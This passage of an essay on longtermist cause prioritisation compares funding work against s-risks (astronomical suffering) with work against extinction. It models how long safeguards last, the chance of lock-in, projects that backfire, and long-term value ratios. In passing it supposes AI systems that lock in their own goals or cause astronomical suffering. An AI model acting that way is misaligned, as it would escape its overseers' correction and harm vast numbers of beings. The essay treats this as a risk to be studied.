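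The last column separates the two causes more clearly, because the case for work against extinction depends on some reason to expect that the survivors' future will be better than an empty one. Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, doubts that anyone can make this forecast. Philip Tetlock studied political and economic experts for 20 years and found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead, whereas published estimates of the future's value assume good lives for between 100 million and 10 billion years. If we knew nothing about whether the far future would be good, the good and bad possibilities would cancel out on average, and Kruus finds that some global health charities would then do more good than work against extinction.

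The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and total ignorance is an extreme assumption. Kruus calls it plausible but considers partial ignorance probable. Work against suffering avoids this problem, since we can know that a century of misery would make the future worse without knowing whether the future will be good. But this work also depends on forecasting whether its effects will last. If experts can't predict politics ten years ahead, nobody can say with confidence that a law will hold for 10,000 years.

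### When the shorter gain is worth more

To compare the two kinds of work, we multiply the change in probability that an effort buys by the value of each century it affects, and by the number of centuries the effect lasts. With the durations from the three-state model, early s-risk work does more good when:

stakes advantage × influence advantage > 1 + (a + b)/h

The right-hand side is the ratio for the ban on suffering digital minds, which is 21 when the lapse and catch-up rates are each 1% per century and the extinction rate is 0.1%. The stakes advantage is how much better a century is with the safeguard than without it, divided by the average value of a century of civilisation. The influence advantage is the change in probability that the s-risk grant produces, divided by the change that an extinction grant of the same size produces.

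Suppose a century with the safeguard is worth 1 and a century without it is worth −0.5, a difference of 1.5. A civilisation that starts with the safeguard and keeps losing and regaining it has an average value of about 0.29 per century. The stakes advantage is the ratio of these two figures, about 5. If a donor's money changes the probability of the ban five times as much as it would change the probability of extinction, multiplying that by the stakes advantage gives about 26, and the ban is the better choice. If the money changes the two probabilities equally, preventing extinction does about four times as much good.

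The stakes advantage has no upper limit, because the average value of a century can be close to zero. If that average is negative, the condition no longer applies, since saving civilisation would then do harm in expectation. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi describe a view on which a happy civilisation of a hundred billion people is already close to the best possible future, while a miserable future keeps getting worse as more beings suffer in it. There are roughly 10^22 star systems within reach, so on this view the worst future would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best one is good. No ratio in the six cases comes near that number. But the same view makes humanity's survival bad in expectation unless the chance of the worst future is below about 1 in 10^22. MacAskill and Assadi point out other problems, such as that it makes the value of what we do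 today depend on how well ancient societies and alien civilisations fared. It would be unwise to let a view this contested settle how a donor spends money.

The influence advantage, by contrast, has a limit, because a probability can't fall below zero. If an s-risk is 30 times less likely than extinction, and a grant would cut either probability by the same fraction, the influence advantage is 1/30. The stakes advantage would then have to exceed 630. DiGiovanni accepts that the worst s-risks are probably much less likely than extinction, but gives two reasons why a grant might cut their probability by a larger fraction. Few people work on them, so the cheapest opportunities may still be open. And preventing an AI from causing astronomical suffering may require only rough steering of its preferences, while bringing the risk of misaligned AI close to zero may require fundamental changes in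 how companies build AI. These reasons are sensible, but they aren't yet enough to estimate the influence advantage.

### If there is some chance of lock-in

We get the factor of 21 by assuming that we know the rates. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of lock-in raised the safeguard's average duration to 143 centuries. This cuts the factor to 7, and lock-in supplies 70% of the safeguard's expected value.

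The table gives the factor for other chances of lock-in. The last column uses a much faster rate of fading, 92% per century, inferred from American referendums.

| Chance of lock-in | Factor if gains otherwise fade at 2% per century | Factor if gains otherwise fade at 92% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 920 |
| 1% | 17.5 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 9.9 |
| One in three | 2.7 | 3.0 |

For a safeguard that usually fades within a century or two, the factor is 920 if lock-in is impossible and less than 10 if lock-in has a 10% chance. If L is the chance of lock-in, the expected duration is at least L/h centuries, even if we count no gain when lock-in doesn't happen. Averting extinction gains 1/h centuries, so the factor is at most 1/L. This assumes that the stakes and the donor's influence are the same whether or not lock-in happens.

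The limit also holds if civilisation spreads through the galaxy. The penalty for drift in that case was about 190,000, but a 10% chance of lock-in reduces it to 10, because a locked-in safeguard spreads with the civilisation. People who expect an enormous future therefore have the most reason to care about the chance of lock-in, and much less reason to care whether ordinary laws last for one century or ten.

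The 10% must be the chance that both conditions would be permanent. If only the safeguard would be permanent, the gain lasts 91 centuries even in the lucky case, as it did for the ban in an unamendable constitution. The factor is then 19.

### Objections to relying on lock-in

A critic may object that most of the value now comes from an unlikely outcome, though a 10% chance is not very small and people routinely insure against less likely events. But the donor's effect on the probability is also tiny, and Tarsney was uneasy about research whose value depended on multiplying several small probabilities. His worry applies to both causes, since most of the expected value of averting an extinction also came from the chance of a low extinction rate. A donor who ignores unlikely long futures would have to ignore them in both calculations.

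The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group that works on s-risks, concedes that nobody can calculate the precise probability of one, but argues that it isn't low enough to neglect. It says the beginnings are already visible in factory farming, in AI research that pays little attention to non-human welfare, and in the growing interest in settling space. These examples are good evidence that people will tolerate suffering on a huge scale, but weaker evidence that the suffering would be permanent, which the lock-in calculation depends on.

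A more damaging possibility is that we have the least influence where lock-in is strongest. On Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson distinguishes two ways values could stop changing. An immortal ruler could take over the world and forbid change, or competition among many groups could select the values that spread best. Under competition, an early campaign for kindness would make little difference, because the same values would eventually win either way. A takeover leaves more room for influence, but governments and companies with far more money than any s-risk charity would also be trying to decide who takes over.

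Suppose a campaigner has only a tenth as much influence in worlds that lock in as in worlds that drift. The 10% chance of lock-in then adds 10 centuries instead of 100, the average falls to 53, and the factor goes back up to 19. The upper limit rises from 10 to 100. If the campaigner instead has three times as much influence in the worlds that lock in, the factor falls to about 3. That could happen if a few people were about to write the rules for the first AI systems that can protect their own goals, and nobody else had advised them about suffering. A donor who wants to rely on lock-in therefore has to explain how a particular project would affect it, as well as why lock-in is likely.

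### Efforts that make things worse

All of these calculations assume that the work pushes in the right direction. In *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, Friederich (2025) argues that serious attempts to shape the far future are prone to backfire. To affect the far future on purpose, we have to find a chain of causes that works reliably under many different conditions. Such chains usually run alongside equally reliable ones that push the other way, and it is very hard to tell which will prevail.

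He gives the example of research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by putting particles in the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. The research might lead governments to use the method and reduce warming, or it might persuade them that they needn't cut emissions, and so increase warming. Reducing nuclear arsenals could make a first strike more tempting by weakening the other side's ability to retaliate. Research on more dangerous pathogens, meant to prepare us for pandemics, could cause one through a laboratory leak. A safety-minded company that tries to stay ahead in AI could hasten the arrival of systems that nobody knows how to control. Even publicising a danger can give ideas to people who want to cause it.

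Friederich contrasts this with malaria nets. GiveWell could use the charity's record to check whether free nets made mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, damaged local markets, caused resentment between recipients and others, or drew skilled workers away from better uses of their time. Nobody has a record of a campaign's effects after a thousand years.

His examples mostly concern extinction and climate change, but s-risk work has the same problem. DiGiovanni warns that progress in aligning AI with its owners' intentions would also help a malevolent owner, and that an AI with ordinary human values might spread sentient life through space without preventing its suffering. Encouraging people to settle space to relieve wild animals' suffering elsewhere would also give them the means to cause more of it.

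If a project has a 55% chance of improving the odds and a 45% chance of worsening them by the same amount, its expected effect is a tenth of what it would be if it were certain to help. That reduces the influence advantage of whichever cause has the less reliable projects. Lock-in makes mistakes permanent but doesn't change how likely they are. In the example with a 10% chance of lock-in, 70% of the expected harm from a project that backfires would also come from the worlds that lock in.

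Friederich accepts that a focus on the far future is at least defensible if humanity faces unusual danger now, or if AI may soon fix our civilisation's values for millions of years. His objection is only that we would still have to weigh good and bad effects that we can barely estimate. His argument shows that this weighing is hard, but not that the effects cancel out. Some projects also look safer than his examples. A telescope that finds dangerous asteroids has few obvious ways to do harm, and researchers can test surrogate goals for side effects in today's language models before anyone relies on them.

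### A safer world that is slightly worse

Preventing extinction can also backfire by lowering the quality of the future. MacAskill and Assadi use their imagined world government to argue against Maxipok, Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids an existential catastrophe. Someone following Maxipok would accept the government, even though it removes only a 1% risk of extinction and makes civilisation permanently 5% less valuable.

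They split the effect of any action into two parts:

overall gain = (change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe) × (value of the future without the action) + (chance of avoiding catastrophe with the action) × (change in the value of the future)

If a future in which we survive without the government is worth 100, the first part is 1% of 100, or 1, and the second is 100% of −5, or −5. Accepting the government is therefore a net loss of 4.

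The loss is five times the gain. If the 5% reduction applied to only a fifth of the future's value, the loss would be 1, equal to the gain from the government. With a constant value per century and an extinction rate of 0.1% per century, the first 223 centuries contain a fifth of the expected value. The authoritarian controls would therefore cancel the benefit of preventing extinction even if they ended after about 22,000 years. If value grew with the cube of time, they would have to last about ten times as long, because more of the value would come late.

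People who doubt that political arrangements last have a reason to accept the government. Suppose the controls fade as the ban did, because later people abolish them or because similar controls would have come anyway. If these two rates add up to more than 0.4% per century, the reduction applies to less than a fifth of the future's value, and the government is worth having. At the earlier combined rate of 2%, the loss is only about 0.24 times the benefit. A 10% chance of lock-in raises it to about 0.7 times the benefit, and a chance above 16% makes the loss large enough to reject the government. MacAskill and Assadi stipulate that the loss is permanent, so the example doesn't show that such losses would last. It does show that even a small permanent loss can matter more than a 1% risk of extinction.

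A small risk of a terrible future can also cancel the benefit of removing the 1% extinction risk. Suppose the government leaves civilisation's ordinary value unchanged but might turn into a permanent tyranny. If the tyranny would be as bad as the expected future was good, a 0.5% chance of it cancels the benefit. If it would be ten times as bad as that, a chance of about 1 in 1,100 is enough.

*Conflicting effects of existential risk mitigation*, a forum post, warns that preventing human extinction lengthens the time in which humans could cause astronomical suffering. Reducing s-risks, in turn, makes survival more valuable. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* compares survival to buying more tickets in a lottery that has s-risks among its outcomes, and s-risk work to improving the tickets we already hold. In the example where a century without the safeguard is worth −0.5, saving a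 civilisation that has the safeguard is worth 286. If reformers first halved the lapse rate permanently, saving it would be worth 531. A donor who cares mostly about extinction therefore has some reason to want s-risk work to succeed.

### Scoring by how long the loss lasts

The comparison so far has relied on very uncertain guesses about how much each grant changes the probabilities. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, avoid these guesses by starting from what governments already spend. A later version appeared as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025).

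They assume that governments care only about people alive now and divide a fixed budget sensibly among possible disasters. Governments then spend on each disaster until the last dollar does as much good for present people as it would anywhere else. If the last million dollars spent on any disaster saves ten present lives in expectation, it cuts the probability of a disaster that would kill all eight billion people by 1.25 in a billion. It cuts the probability of a disaster that would kill a tenth of them by 12.5 in a billion, ten times as much. A donor who adds a small sum can expect similar results.

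If this donor values future people equally, the best disaster to work on is the one with the highest long-term value ratio:

long-term value ratio = share of all present and future lives lost ÷ share of present lives lost

Extinction destroys 100% of present and future lives, so it always scores 1. Alexandrie gives the example of a catastrophe that kills 10% of the people now alive. If the population later recovers, the catastrophe destroys less than 10% of future lives and scores below 1. If the population stays 10% smaller permanently, the catastrophe scores 1, and preventing it is as cost-effective as preventing extinction.

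So the priority of preventing extinction depends on recovery, which plays the same part as the catch-up rate does for the ban. Alexandrie and Eden examine recovery under three accounts of how many children people have. If natural resources limit the population, as Thomas Malthus thought, the survivors have more land each and raise more children until the population recovers. If social norms decide family size, the population doesn't recover. Economists' standard model of fertility gives a mixed answer, because a shortage of workers makes people richer but also means they give up more income when they spend time on children. With ordinary values for the model's inputs, catastrophes that kill more than about 13% of people reduce the long-run population by a larger share than they kill. Alexandrie and Eden warn against relying on that result.

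They are more confident about cases that destroy people and capital together. If a nuclear war killed half of all people and destroyed half of all factories and buildings, each survivor would have as much equipment as before, wages wouldn't change, and people would have as many children as they otherwise would have. The population would stay at half its expected size. This assumes that the same fertility behaviour continues indefinitely, which they question because technology could change reproduction so much.

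The ratio counts lives, but an s-risk may leave the number of lives unchanged or even raise it, so we can use value instead. Suppose a tyranny would reduce present people's welfare by 30%, and a century under it would be as bad as a free century is good. Each affected century then loses 200% of its value. If the loss lasts a seventh as long as extinction's, as it does with a 10% chance of lock-in, the long-run loss is about 29% and the ratio is about 0.95. If a century under the tyranny is ten times as bad as a free century is good, the ratio is about 5. Work against this tyranny could therefore be about as cost-effective as work against extinction, or several times more, even though its effects last a seventh as long.

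The ban on suffering digital minds is harder to score. Present people lose nothing if it fails to pass, since the minds don't exist yet, so the ratio divides by zero and is infinite. That doesn't make the ban infinitely cost-effective. Alexandrie and Eden note, in discussing faster settlement of space, that their method works only for problems on which governments spend something. When governments spend nothing, we learn only that the first dollar would do less for present people than a dollar spent elsewhere. This could be because nobody now alive would benefit, in which case cheap opportunities may remain, or because nothing can be done. The ratio is then only an upper limit on cost-effectiveness, and an infinite upper limit doesn't help a donor decide. For s-risks that governments ignore, we still need a direct estimate of how much difference the work makes.

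### Which work the analysis favours

*Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* lists five kinds of work that have substantial support among people concerned with s-risks: building a movement, promoting concern for suffering, promoting cooperation, making AI safer in the worst cases, and guarding against malevolent people in power. The model has quite different implications for them.

Early work to keep cruel people out of power is valuable because one success can last without upkeep until the next dangerous candidate appears. People who don't care about the far future also support it, since few people want to live under a sadist. It is less valuable if permanent rule is technically impossible or if dangerous candidates will keep appearing for thousands of years.

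Worst-case AI safety is a strong option if only a few generations of systems remain before one can protect its own goals. Much of its advantage depends on choosing projects unlikely to backfire. DiGiovanni considers research on cooperation between AI systems more robust than general alignment work, because fewer of its likely side effects would increase suffering. Cooperation research is also more neglected. Methods that researchers can test now and that later developers can reuse are better still.

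Decisions about space and about the first powerful institutions may also have lasting effects. If groups that settle different stars can defend them indefinitely, their borders might last even if the laws within them change. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that slightly increasing the share held by groups with better values would then slightly improve the whole far future. For s-risks, the most valuable change would be to keep territory away from groups that want others to suffer. MacAskill and Assadi also recommend that the institutions governing AGI divide power among several countries and companies. This should make a single tyrant less likely, but it could also leave more groups able to threaten one another.

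The ratio of durations leaves out one advantage of promoting cooperation. If a treaty prevents a war that would have killed everyone, that benefit fades only at the extinction rate, even if the treaty collapses soon afterwards. A donor should count that benefit as preventing extinction and apply the larger penalty only to the other benefits of cooperation.

General campaigns to make people care more about suffering are less valuable on this analysis, because the lapse rate and the catch-up rate are both probably high. How much less valuable depends on when lock-in happens. At the rate inferred from the American referendums, a change in attitudes keeps about 76% of its effect after 30 years, 40% after a century and 6% after three centuries. A campaign that shapes what people believe when they write the rules for AGI could therefore do lasting good even if its influence on public opinion disappeared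 soon afterwards. The same campaign would do very little if lock-in were a thousand years away.

Building a movement has similar weaknesses, but its members can change their plans as they learn more. Building one is most valuable if it would grow slowly once people need it, and least valuable if an obvious danger would quickly attract thousands of capable recruits anyway. Laws about technologies that may be centuries away are a poor choice because they can lapse before they protect anyone.

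A safeguard's estimated value should also be lower when other safeguards could prevent the same suffering. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* suggests that the worst outcomes probably arise when several risk factors occur together. Suppose astronomical suffering occurs only if three independent safeguards are all missing, and each is missing half the time. Securing one helps only in the quarter of cases where the other two are missing, so the ban would avert about 12 centuries of suffering instead of 48. The ban would be just as durable, but the donor would need four times the advantage in stakes or influence to justify choosing it over work against extinction.
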